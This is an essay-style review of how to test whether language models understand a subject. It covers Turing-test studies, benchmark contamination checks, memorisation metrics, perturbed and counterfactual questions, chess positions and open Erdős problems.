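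Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument defeats the Turing test. McDermott goes further and doubts that the table would be stupid. If people wrote its entries, the intelligence was theirs. But if an engineer derived the entries automatically from a program that modelled a mind, the table is that program in another form, and McDermott thinks nobody can rule out that it has the same mental states. His claim is harder to believe than Shieber's, and an evaluator doesn't need to accept it.

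### Two black boxes

The counting argument shows what a model can't be doing. A fable by Dennett gives some idea of what it might be doing instead.

*Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) is a fable about two boxes connected by a wire. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Button *a* always makes the red light flash, and button *b* the green. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different pattern of 10,000 bits. If they alter a pattern, the amber light almost always comes on. Each box contains a computer, and the scientists can trace every step from a given pattern to its light, but they can't find what the patterns that trigger the red light have in common.

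The builders, Al and Bo, then explain how the boxes work. Each had filled a computer with facts about the world and a program for drawing conclusions from them. Pressing button *a* makes box A choose an English sentence that it classifies as true and send it to box B in standard computer code. Box B checks the sentence against its own facts and flashes red if it also classifies the sentence as true. Pressing button *b* makes box A send a sentence it classifies as false. Most altered patterns are not English. Once the scientists know this, any of them can make as many new red patterns as they like by writing true sentences such as "Whales don't fly" in the same code.

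A list of all the red patterns would be impractically long, while "a sentence box B counts as true" is short and covers patterns nobody has sent yet. Dennett says that only descriptions in terms of meaning can specify what the red patterns have in common in a "compact, generative, explanatory way". The blogger jacktlab applies this to language models in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*. If a small machine predicts the colours of new patterns correctly, it has probably found the rule, since it is too small to store the list. The small Llama processed nearly 2,000 tokens of text for each of its weights. It had to compress that text to predict it well, and the best way to predict what people will write next is to model what they mean.

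This is a good argument that models find regularities, but it doesn't show which ones. Spelling, grammar and the usual order of points in an essay on inflation are all regularities, and a model can save space with any of them. In the fable, Al and Bo built their toy because they had lost interest in the systems inside it. Someone who only watched the lights would never have guessed that, or that the systems could generate and check true sentences but were not much good at solving interesting problems.

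### Templates escape the count

The round-trip template from the driving puzzle is one line long and gives the right answer for every pair of speeds, which is more questions than any table could hold. The counting argument doesn't apply to the template, which doesn't need a separate entry for each question.

In McDermott's example, an interrogator says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. Block's machine needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with a labelled slot for the name needs only one. McDermott doesn't allow such devices in Block's machine, because with them it would be just a program, and could be a clever one. He also doubts that a few such tricks would shrink the table enough to matter, which seems right for a programmer with a short list of tricks.

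A trained network could have a long list of templates, though. For example, a template for questions about inflation, with slots for a country, a product and a cause, would cover a billion questions if each slot had a thousand possible fillings. Ten thousand such templates might be enough for a model to pass most first-year exams. Long, free questioning therefore rules out a pure lookup table, but not a large stock of templates and partial rules. To judge whether a model has more than that, an evaluator needs to know how often it fails and on which questions.

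### Setting the scope and the pass mark

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose a definition of understanding that an evaluator can test by sampling. The definition starts from a *scope*, a set of questions with the probability of drawing each one. For simple arithmetic, the scope might come from a rule such as "pick two numbers up to a million and one of the four operations". A school pupil and a professional mathematician would get different scopes. A scope that includes a question also includes its natural rewordings.

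Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. "I don't know" is a terrible answer to "What is 1 + 1?" but an excellent one to an unsolved problem. To count as understanding the scope, a system must have an average score that reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and must almost never give a *ridiculous* answer, one that scores 0. The limit on ridiculous answers might be one in a thousand.

That limit matters most for telling understanding from a stock of templates. A student who is out of her depth often knows it and hedges, but a template applied in the wrong place can produce nonsense as fluently as correct answers. If a tutor explains prices well all term but once tells the class that a country can cure inflation by printing larger banknotes, parents will reasonably wonder whether the tutor understood the rest.

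Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask a random sample and calculate how far its results could differ from those for the full scope. About 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average score, but ridiculous answers are rarer, so estimating how often they occur takes more. For a system to have a 95 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, such answers must make up no more than about 0.05 per cent of the total. Confirming this takes something like 10,000 questions. At ten dollars to mark each answer, that costs $100,000, and the evaluator has to pay it again for the next version of the model.

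Explanations can reduce the number of questions an examiner needs to ask. If a system answers a multiplication question and also gives an exact procedure for multiplying, the examiner can check the procedure and give credit for every question it covers. If half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, she can then ask all her remaining questions about literature, and each is worth between two and four questions from the original mixture.

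Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that this relies on the optimistic assumptions that the system used the procedure it gave and would do so reliably. With language models, those assumptions are often in dispute. A model can give the rule for average speed and still get its number from a template. Relying on an explanation is safest when it is code that the examiner runs to get the answers. If the explanation is in prose, she should check a few further cases before giving it much credit.

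They concluded that, by this standard, the language models of the time didn't understand any nontrivial subject. Models have improved a lot since then, and only new tests could show whether the conclusion still holds.

### What 300 correct answers show

The simplest case is a perfect score. Suppose a model would get a fraction *p* of the questions in the scope wrong. Its chance of getting a random question right is 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting *n* independent random questions all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So a model that would get 1 per cent or more of the questions in the scope wrong has less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score on 300 questions.

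The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If all *n* answers are correct, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. That is 1 per cent for 300 questions and 0.3 per cent for 1,000. A perfect score on a twenty-question quiz only puts the error rate below about 14 per cent.

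The 95 per cent describes how often the method works over many tests, so a developer who tests twenty versions of a model and reports only the best has shown much less than the formula suggests. If each version errs on 1 per cent of questions, about one of the twenty will get a perfect score on the 300-question paper by luck. Even one wrong answer in 300 raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

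A more serious problem is that the bound covers only the collection of questions from which the evaluator drew her sample. Suppose 199 in every 200 questions in her collection are textbook questions about inflation and one is novel, like the earlier question about automatic wage rises. A model that answers every textbook question correctly and fails every novel one has an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and about a 22 per cent chance of a perfect score on 300 questions. The bound calculated from a perfect score would be true of the model's error rate, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the model understood inflation. A larger sample from the same collection would catch some of the failures, but the evaluator would then report a score of about 99.5 per cent, which would still look excellent.

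She needs a separate sample of novel questions, with its own result, and comparing the two results fairly takes further statistics. Her questions also have to be independent. If she makes 300 questions by changing the numbers in ten puzzles, she learns only how the model handles those ten puzzles.

Even a careful evaluator can't draw at random from "all questions about inflation", because no such list exists. Unlike the darts in Shieber's example, which are equally likely to land anywhere on the board, the questions people make up tend to cover the same few parts of a topic.

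### What interrogators ask

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recorded what people do when they are free to ask anything. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

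GPT-4.5 and Llama each played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. The other added the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With the persona, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, more often than they chose the real person. They chose Llama in 56 per cent, which is not reliably different from chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and Llama to 38. GPT-4o, which played only without the persona, scored 21 per cent, and ELIZA scored 23.

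Dennett had thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the Turing test, and by Turing's standard of indistinguishability GPT-4.5 did. (Writers often give the pass mark as fooling 30 per cent of interrogators for five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a prediction Turing made about the year 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats both the time limit and the success rate as adjustable.)

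GPT-4.5's pass doesn't by itself refute the quick-probe assumption, since the model may well have many of the wider abilities in question. Refuting it would take a system that passed and then turned out to lack them. But the details suggest that these conversations were a poor test of anything like understanding. Small talk about jobs or daily activities came up in 61 per cent of games, and questions about opinions, feelings and the like in 50 per cent. Only 12 per cent included a question about knowledge or reasoning, even counting questions about current events. The interrogators weren't trying to find out what the other party knew, and the median game contained eight messages, hardly enough for an economist to find out what a student knows about inflation.

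The effect of the persona is more telling. Adding it raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent by changing the model's manner but not its weights, so the model understood inflation equally well in both cases. Interrogators most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of writing, such as a typo. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a witness didn't know something "that any AI should know", so the model had to hide some of its knowledge to pass.

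ELIZA's score also shows how weak the probe was. ELIZA forms replies by matching patterns in a sentence, and it has almost no other abilities. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators could spot a weak system. On average they could, but in nearly one game in four the interrogator judged that ELIZA, rather than the person, was the human.

So the study shows that casual talk is a weak probe, but it doesn't refute the quick-probe assumption for harder examinations. However, if every pass that someone finds embarrassing becomes evidence of bad questioning, no result could ever count against the assumption. Its defenders should therefore say in advance what a good probe is. Two reasonable requirements are that it should almost never pass a system as simple as ELIZA and that people who know the subject should write the questions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which tests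 a model in Finnish, mentions a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. Robert French's "subcognitive" questions take another approach, testing for associations that people pick up without noticing.

### Tests that nobody can prepare for

Before their main study, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that did best. This was sensible, because they wanted to know whether any system could pass, but it means that GPT-4.5 was given instructions selected for passing the test. Dennett saw the same weakness in his city test. A small town that wanted to pass could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a dumpling chef, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. It would then have everything on the list but lack the other qualities the list was meant to indicate.

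How much a passed test shows about understanding depends on what the developers were aiming at. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a program written to schedule buses could also explain inflation well, that would be strong evidence of general ability. The same explanation would be much weaker evidence if it came from a system whose developers had spent months preparing it for economics exams. Language models usually fall between these cases, because they learn from text on all kinds of subjects but their developers know which tests customers look at.

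Evaluators can make a test harder to prepare for by keeping the questions secret and varying the kind of task as well as the topic. If developers expect essay questions on inflation, an evaluator can instead ask the model to mark a confused pupil's essay or advise a landlord who is setting next year's rent. Someone who understands inflation can do these things without special practice, but someone who has only prepared the essay may not be able to. The evaluator should give the same tasks to people who know the subject, because if they also fail a task, the model's failure is not evidence that it lacks understanding.

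Secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to trust. Shieber points out that an unscripted examination convinces only the person who conducts it, because someone who reads the transcript can't tell whether the examiner kept to subjects the system handles well. Evaluators can publish their questions afterwards, and sceptics can write their own. Either way, a question loses much of its value after one use, since a company that runs a model on its own servers may keep what users type and train on it later. Good new questions take experts a long time to write, so evaluators often adapt old ones.

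## Checking for recall and changing the question

Before relying on an old question, an evaluator can check whether the model has memorised it, then alter the question and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Both steps take little effort, but their results are easy to misread. A model can restore text it never trained on, and it can fail an altered question for reasons unrelated to memory.

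### Searching for the question

When a developer publishes a model's training text, an evaluator can search it for the test questions. She takes every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a question and looks for each run in the text. A twenty-word question has thirteen such runs, and a document that contains ten of them almost certainly contains the question. The search can miss a paraphrase or translation, which may share none of the runs.

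Most developers of leading models keep their training text secret, so outsiders search the web for test questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for MMLU, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched for the opening words of each. They flagged a question as contaminated if extracts from the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8 per cent of the questions overall. The rate for philosophy was 67 per cent, but that is only six questions out of nine.

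A question's presence on the web shows that a model could have trained on it, but not that it did or that it retained anything. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added about four percentage points to accuracy, but they calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, rather than measuring it. Comparing each model's accuracy on the flagged questions with its accuracy on the rest would have been more informative, though even that could mislead if widely copied questions are also easier.

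### Hiding part of the question

The evaluator can also hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar did this in two ways with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. In one version, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. Knowing the subject shouldn't help much with this, since a question has many possible wrong answers. In the other version, they hid the longest substantial word in the question.

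On average, the models restored the hidden option word for word in 14 per cent of cases and the hidden word in 47 per cent. The paper counts a question as contaminated if the model restored the word or if its version of the option overlapped with the original by at least half. By that rule 72.5 per cent of the questions were contaminated.

That figure is probably far too high. The paper compares the 47 per cent with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, which is close to zero. But someone who reads "Which gas do plants release when they use ____ to make sugar?" can supply "sunlight" without having seen the question before. Hidden options can be predictable too. If the other three are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is probably "neither I nor II". A fairer baseline would come from new questions in the same style, written after the model's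 training ended. If a model restored 47 per cent of the hidden words in old questions and 40 per cent in new ones, only the seven-point difference could be attributed to memorisation.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 seem to come from a fault in the test. The model never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, 77 per cent. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the gist of the questions without the wording. But it answered only 29 per cent of their ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. One simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 gave long answers that the scoring program handled badly. A long answer rarely matches a short phrase exactly but may well contain half of the phrase's words.

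The method is still useful if the evaluator is selective about which matches she counts. A model's exact reproduction of a long, oddly worded wrong option is hard to explain without memorisation, so a few such cases should carry more weight than hundreds of restored single words.

### Likely text and memorised text

A common definition of memorisation has the same weakness. It counts a training passage as memorised if the model, given the beginning, is likely to produce the rest. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may well continue with "John Doe". That exact sentence may be in the training text, but "John Doe" is such a common placeholder that the model might have produced it anyway.

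Their *prior-aware* measure compares two probabilities. One is the probability of the continuation *s* after its own prompt *p*. The other is its probability in general. To estimate this, they give the model thousands of passages drawn at random from the training text and average the probability of *s* after each. The passage counts as memorised only if

P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*,

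where *m* and *n* are thresholds that the evaluator sets. In words, the continuation has to be reasonably likely after its own prompt, and much likelier there than elsewhere.

In an example with invented numbers, *m* is 0.01 and *n* is 100. A model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.2 after the murder prompt and an average of 0.01 after random passages. The ratio is 20, so this doesn't count as memorised. The same model gives "Ottoline Ferrick" a probability of 0.2 after "The lighthouse at Skerrow was designed by" and an average of 0.00001 elsewhere. The ratio is 20,000, so this does count. Both names would get the same result under the common definition.

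Tiwari and colleagues applied the measure to Llama and OPT, two older families of models with open training data. In the largest of these models, between 55 and 90 per cent of the passages that count as memorised under the common definition failed the stricter test. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. In a separate set of passages that each occur only once in the training text, about 40 per cent of those that met the common definition failed the stricter test.

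Training one model with a passage and another without it is the most direct way to find out what the passage contributes, but it takes too much compute to do often. Tiwari and colleagues did this for 50 passages with very small models, and the results correlated with their measure at 0.71. That correlation is high enough for ranking passages, but the judgment on any one passage still depends on the evaluator's choice of *n*.

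The measure was designed for studying leaks of private and copyrighted text. When it is used to test understanding, a high ratio doesn't separate recall from reasoning. After "7 × 8 =", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "56", which is rare after random passages, so the ratio is very high whether the model recalled the product or computed it. A low ratio is still evidence that a passage is merely common.

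Talking points are another awkward case because a phrase like "too much money chasing too few goods" is rare in text at large but common in text about inflation. An evaluator could adapt the measure by averaging over passages about inflation instead of random ones. If the phrase is likely after most of them, it is probably a talking point. This requires access to the model's probabilities. Tiwari and colleagues also warn that their way of sampling passages may not suit models later trained on instructions, which include most chatbots.

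### Changing one thing at a time

Proof that a model has memorised a question doesn't show that it needs the memory to answer. Many economists know the standard definition of inflation by heart but could explain inflation without it. Altered questions are better evidence, because a memorised answer should be wrong when the right answer changes. The table shows some altered versions of the earlier driving puzzle, in which the driver goes out at 30 kilometres an hour, returns at 60 and averages 40.

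| Change | Example | What success requires | Other reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | A cyclist rides out at 36 and back at 60 (answer: 45) | More than the stored answer | Harder arithmetic, unusual names |
| Irrelevant clause | "Her car has five seats" | Picking out the quantities that matter | Assuming that every detail matters, as in most school problems |
| Reversed direction | She goes out at 30 and averages 40. How fast does she return? (60) | Using the relation both ways | Extra algebra |
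| Another language | The same puzzle in Finnish | Knowledge that doesn't depend on English wording | Bad translation, weak Finnish |
| Changed rule | "Average speed" now means the average weighted by distance (45) | Following the stated rule instead of habit | Misreading the rule, lack of practice with it |

Passing one of these isn't conclusive. The round-trip template gives the right answer for the cyclist, for instance, and fails when the rule changes.

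Failing an altered question is also inconclusive unless that question is about as hard as the original. A *matched pair* is a familiar question and a novel one that require the same principle and are about equally difficult. Research on school arithmetic shows how easily altering a question can change its difficulty.

### School arithmetic, reworded and renumbered

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates whose names and numbers a program could change. They also tried adding clauses, and *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes one set of problems with irrelevant sentences and another that also has different wording and operations.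 Many people took results like these as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic with 20 models and found that the new names and numbers had a statistically significant effect on only 8 of them. The new numbers also tended to be larger, which explained some of the decline. Where the decline remained, the causes varied. Some models were weak at arithmetic, and others mixed up the quantities in a problem. Only two seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

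An evaluator can avoid mistaking an arithmetic error for a misreading of a word problem by also testing the calculation alone. If a model gets 4,318 × 27 wrong, its failure on a word problem that needs the same product isn't evidence about how it reads word problems.

Newer models cope much better with these changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reused the same 100 problems in August 2026. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting material. The stronger models mostly handled rewording and changes of format.

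*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models are still less accurate on some altered versions of harder problems from competition mathematics. It alters the problems by renaming variables, adding distractions or typing errors, and moving a problem's structure to a new setting. It presents these results as examples, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

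Reddy and Karmakar got less clear results from rewording. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways, once in different words and once with key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5 per cent on the originals to 56.4 on the paraphrases and 54.5 on the descriptions. Llama and Qwen each lost about 15 points on the descriptions. GPT-4o, which had written both versions, lost nothing on the descriptions and gained nine points on the paraphrases.

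The paper treats the drop as a sign that models rely on familiar wording, which probably explains some of it. But a question about "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" requires an extra step that a question about Lincoln doesn't, so the two differ in more than wording. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, with an average drop of 11.5 points in the breakdown by subject and 7.0 in the breakdown by model. The paper links the largest drops, in law and ethics, to contamination, but its own web search found below-average contamination in the broader categories that contain those subjects.

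### Reversed facts and other languages

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that ran from B to A, a failure they called the *reversal curse*. A model might name a film star's mother, for example, but fail to name the star when given the mother. The problem was recall rather than a failure to grasp that "mother of" and "child of" describe the same relation, because models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. They couldn't retrieve the stored fact when given the mother's name, much as people have trouble reciting the alphabet backwards.

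For a technical topic, reversing a relation is more informative than reversing a name. The evaluator might say that inflation has fallen and ask what could have caused it, instead of asking what higher interest rates do to inflation. A good answer lists several causes and says what evidence would separate them. The reversed question is harder than the original, so she should also find out how people who know the subject do on both.

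Changing the language tests whether a model's knowledge depends on particular words. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, start from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" are two ways of presenting the planet Venus. Someone who knows this should give the same facts about Venus under either name. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions, had it translate or paraphrase them, and asked it the new versions. They scored it by the share of questions on which its two answers agreed.

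The model wrote its own translations so that both versions would have the same meaning under its own interpretation. Answers can also be consistent without being correct. A model that gives Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in English and "Marrakesch" in German is consistent, though the capital is Rabat. GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent, even on simple facts, and follow-up tests suggested that its understanding of the task varied with the wording.

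The version they tested dates from June 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Consistent answers can also come from recall, because a model that trained on the same textbook answer in English and German could reproduce it in both languages. Consistency across languages is better evidence of understanding when the topic has a large literature in one language and hardly any in the other.

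### Changing a rule

A *counterfactual variant* is a familiar task with one rule or assumption changed so that the usual answer is wrong. In "Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models such tasks, including addition in base nine. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, 7 + 5 is one nine plus three, so you write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 63. The models often did better than chance on the changed tasks but substantially worse than on the usual ones.

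One would expect this if models relied partly on memorised procedures, but one would also expect it of people, most of whom add slowly and badly in base nine although they understand addition. So a lower score on the variant isn't enough to show rote reproduction. The kind of mistake is more informative. A model that answers 62 is still adding in base ten, while one that answers 64 has probably tried to apply the new rule and slipped.

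The evaluator should also check that the model has understood the change. She can ask it to count up from 15 in base nine, which should give 16, 17, 18 and then 20. If it can't do that, she can't learn much about its ability to add from its mistakes in base-nine addition.

### Chess positions that nobody has studied

In chess, an evaluator can keep the rules fixed and change only how familiar the positions are. She can estimate how much a model has read about a position from how often it occurs in recorded games, without seeing the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this method to build three sets of 500 positions.

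Each *familiar* position occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. A program made the *nearby* positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and keeping only the results that aren't in the database. These still resemble positions from ordinary games. The program made the *random* positions by scattering both kings and up to ten more pieces per side across the board, and such positions would almost never arise in play.

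The models received each position as a line of text and had to suggest the best move. A strong chess program then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which every illegal move received. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves.

| Model | Familiar | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
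| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

(The GPT figures are for moves written as two squares, such as e2e4, and the others are for standard chess notation. The GPT models show the same pattern in both.)

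Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. Finding a good move in a strange position may be hard for anyone, but a bishop moves the same way in every position. They cite an experiment in which human players had to spot a particular kind of check in an unfamiliar notation. The players slowed down but still erred less than 1 per cent of the time.

The quality of the legal moves also fell. In familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much per legal move as a player choosing legal moves at random. In random positions, none of the GPT models did better than that random player unless they used extended reasoning.

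Without extended reasoning, newer models improved mainly where there was more to remember. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 71 per cent in familiar positions, 35 per cent in nearby ones and 9 per cent in random ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70, 11 and 6 per cent respectively.

With moderate rather than minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 77 per cent in familiar positions, 85 per cent in nearby ones and 65 per cent in random ones. It made no illegal moves in 500 nearby positions, none of which is in the database. It still played poorly in random positions, where it lost the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move, about 25 times its loss in familiar ones.

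Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5 per cent in familiar positions and only 3.8 per cent in random ones. But the difference in token use made a lower figure for random positions almost inevitable. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. Since the loss can't fall by more than 100 per cent, even perfect play in random positions would have given a figure of only 5.9 per cent per 1,000 tokens.

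The random positions differ from the others in more than familiarity. In 54 per cent of them the player to move is in check, compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it at once, so most moves are illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the random positions with check and 0.9 per cent of those without, so its remaining difficulty was almost entirely with check. That is still a failure to apply a rule, but a much narrower one than losing track of how the pieces move. Models without extended reasoning made illegal moves more often in random positions even when there was no check.

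Claude's 72 per cent needs a correction too. In 200 of the 500 random positions, its answer hit a length limit because it began reasoning in prose instead of giving only the answer, as instructed. Excluding those cut-off answers lowers its rate to 54 per cent. Claude and Gemini also played with little or no extended reasoning, so the table doesn't show how well they can play.

The study is good evidence that familiarity helped these models a great deal, and weaker evidence that they couldn't do the task without it. Pleiss and colleagues say they can't fully separate novelty from difficulty, and they had no human players try the same positions. An evaluator testing understanding of inflation could use the same design, with questions that become less familiar as they move from American interest rates to wage rules in a small country to an invented economy. She would have the same trouble keeping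 the difficulty equal.

### Questions nobody has answered

Testing a model on an unsolved problem seems to rule out recall, provided nobody has already published a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. The model had found papers containing solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

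Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful test. Bloom picked 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that he thought both important and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Models had no internet access but could consult an offline library of mathematics papers. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

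Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra had a larger budget than intended because its prices weren't yet public and the test charged it at another model's rates. Its failed attempts actually cost about $550 each. They corrected the score by leaving out a third solution, which had cost $405. In further attempts with bigger budgets, the model solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining problems, produced no solutions.

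Erdős posed one of the five in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, but so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

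If the 68 problems were as open as Bloom believed, the model can't have been repeating a finished proof. The checking also rules out a fluent but flawed argument, but it doesn't show how much was new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. On a first look, though, the model's six disproofs of one problem used three distinct arguments, so it is unlikely to have been filling in a single template.

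It is also unclear how far this success extends to the rest of the subject. A model that settles a question about graphs may still explain graph theory badly to a student or misjudge which questions are worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them, which is the harder part of much research.

Failure is even less informative, since nearly every mathematician would fail too. The model may also have found an argument that was too long for it to write out in Lean. Epoch AI reports that an 18-page proof of an earlier AI result became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

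Testing models on a fixed list of problems gives a success rate, which isolated announcements don't. In January 2026, while AI solutions to Erdős problems were going viral, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that one to two per cent of AI attempts on these problems succeeded. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator thezvi, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that October by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems.

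By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in that release. Future models may train on those solutions. Epoch AI says it can drop any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest, but the set of remaining problems will keep shrinking.

Another approach is to use problems that experts have solved but not published. First Proof (2026) set ten of these, from several areas of mathematics, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine. Thirty expert reviewers also graded the writing and the citation of earlier work, and found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

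For most topics, unpublished questions are also more practical than unsolved ones. No computer can check an answer about inflation the way Lean checks a proof, and economists might argue for years over an open question. But an economist can invent a small economy and work out what would happen to its prices, without publishing the answer. If the model fails, she knows that someone who understands inflation could have answered correctly.

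## Asking a model to use a concept it has defined

Inventing unpublished cases is slow, because the economist has to work out each answer herself. A quicker way to look for rote reproduction is to ask a model to define a concept and then use it, such as by recognising or producing an example. A model that has only memorised the textbook definition of inflation should define it well but do badly when asked to use it.

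Researchers noticed a related gap in 2024. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports that GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about text and images that AI systems had generated. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for why exams might miss such failures and presents a large test to find them.

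### What an exam for people assumes

The argument starts from the idea that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, instead of 5-7-5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher who knows the usual mistakes can therefore catch them with a few well-chosen questions.

To make this exact, let *X* be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that gives each piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have, so every member of it except *f\** is a human misunderstanding. A *keystone* is a minimal set *S* of items from *X* such that

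if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

A person who gets every item in the keystone right must have interpreted the concept correctly, because anyone who misunderstood it would get at least one item wrong.

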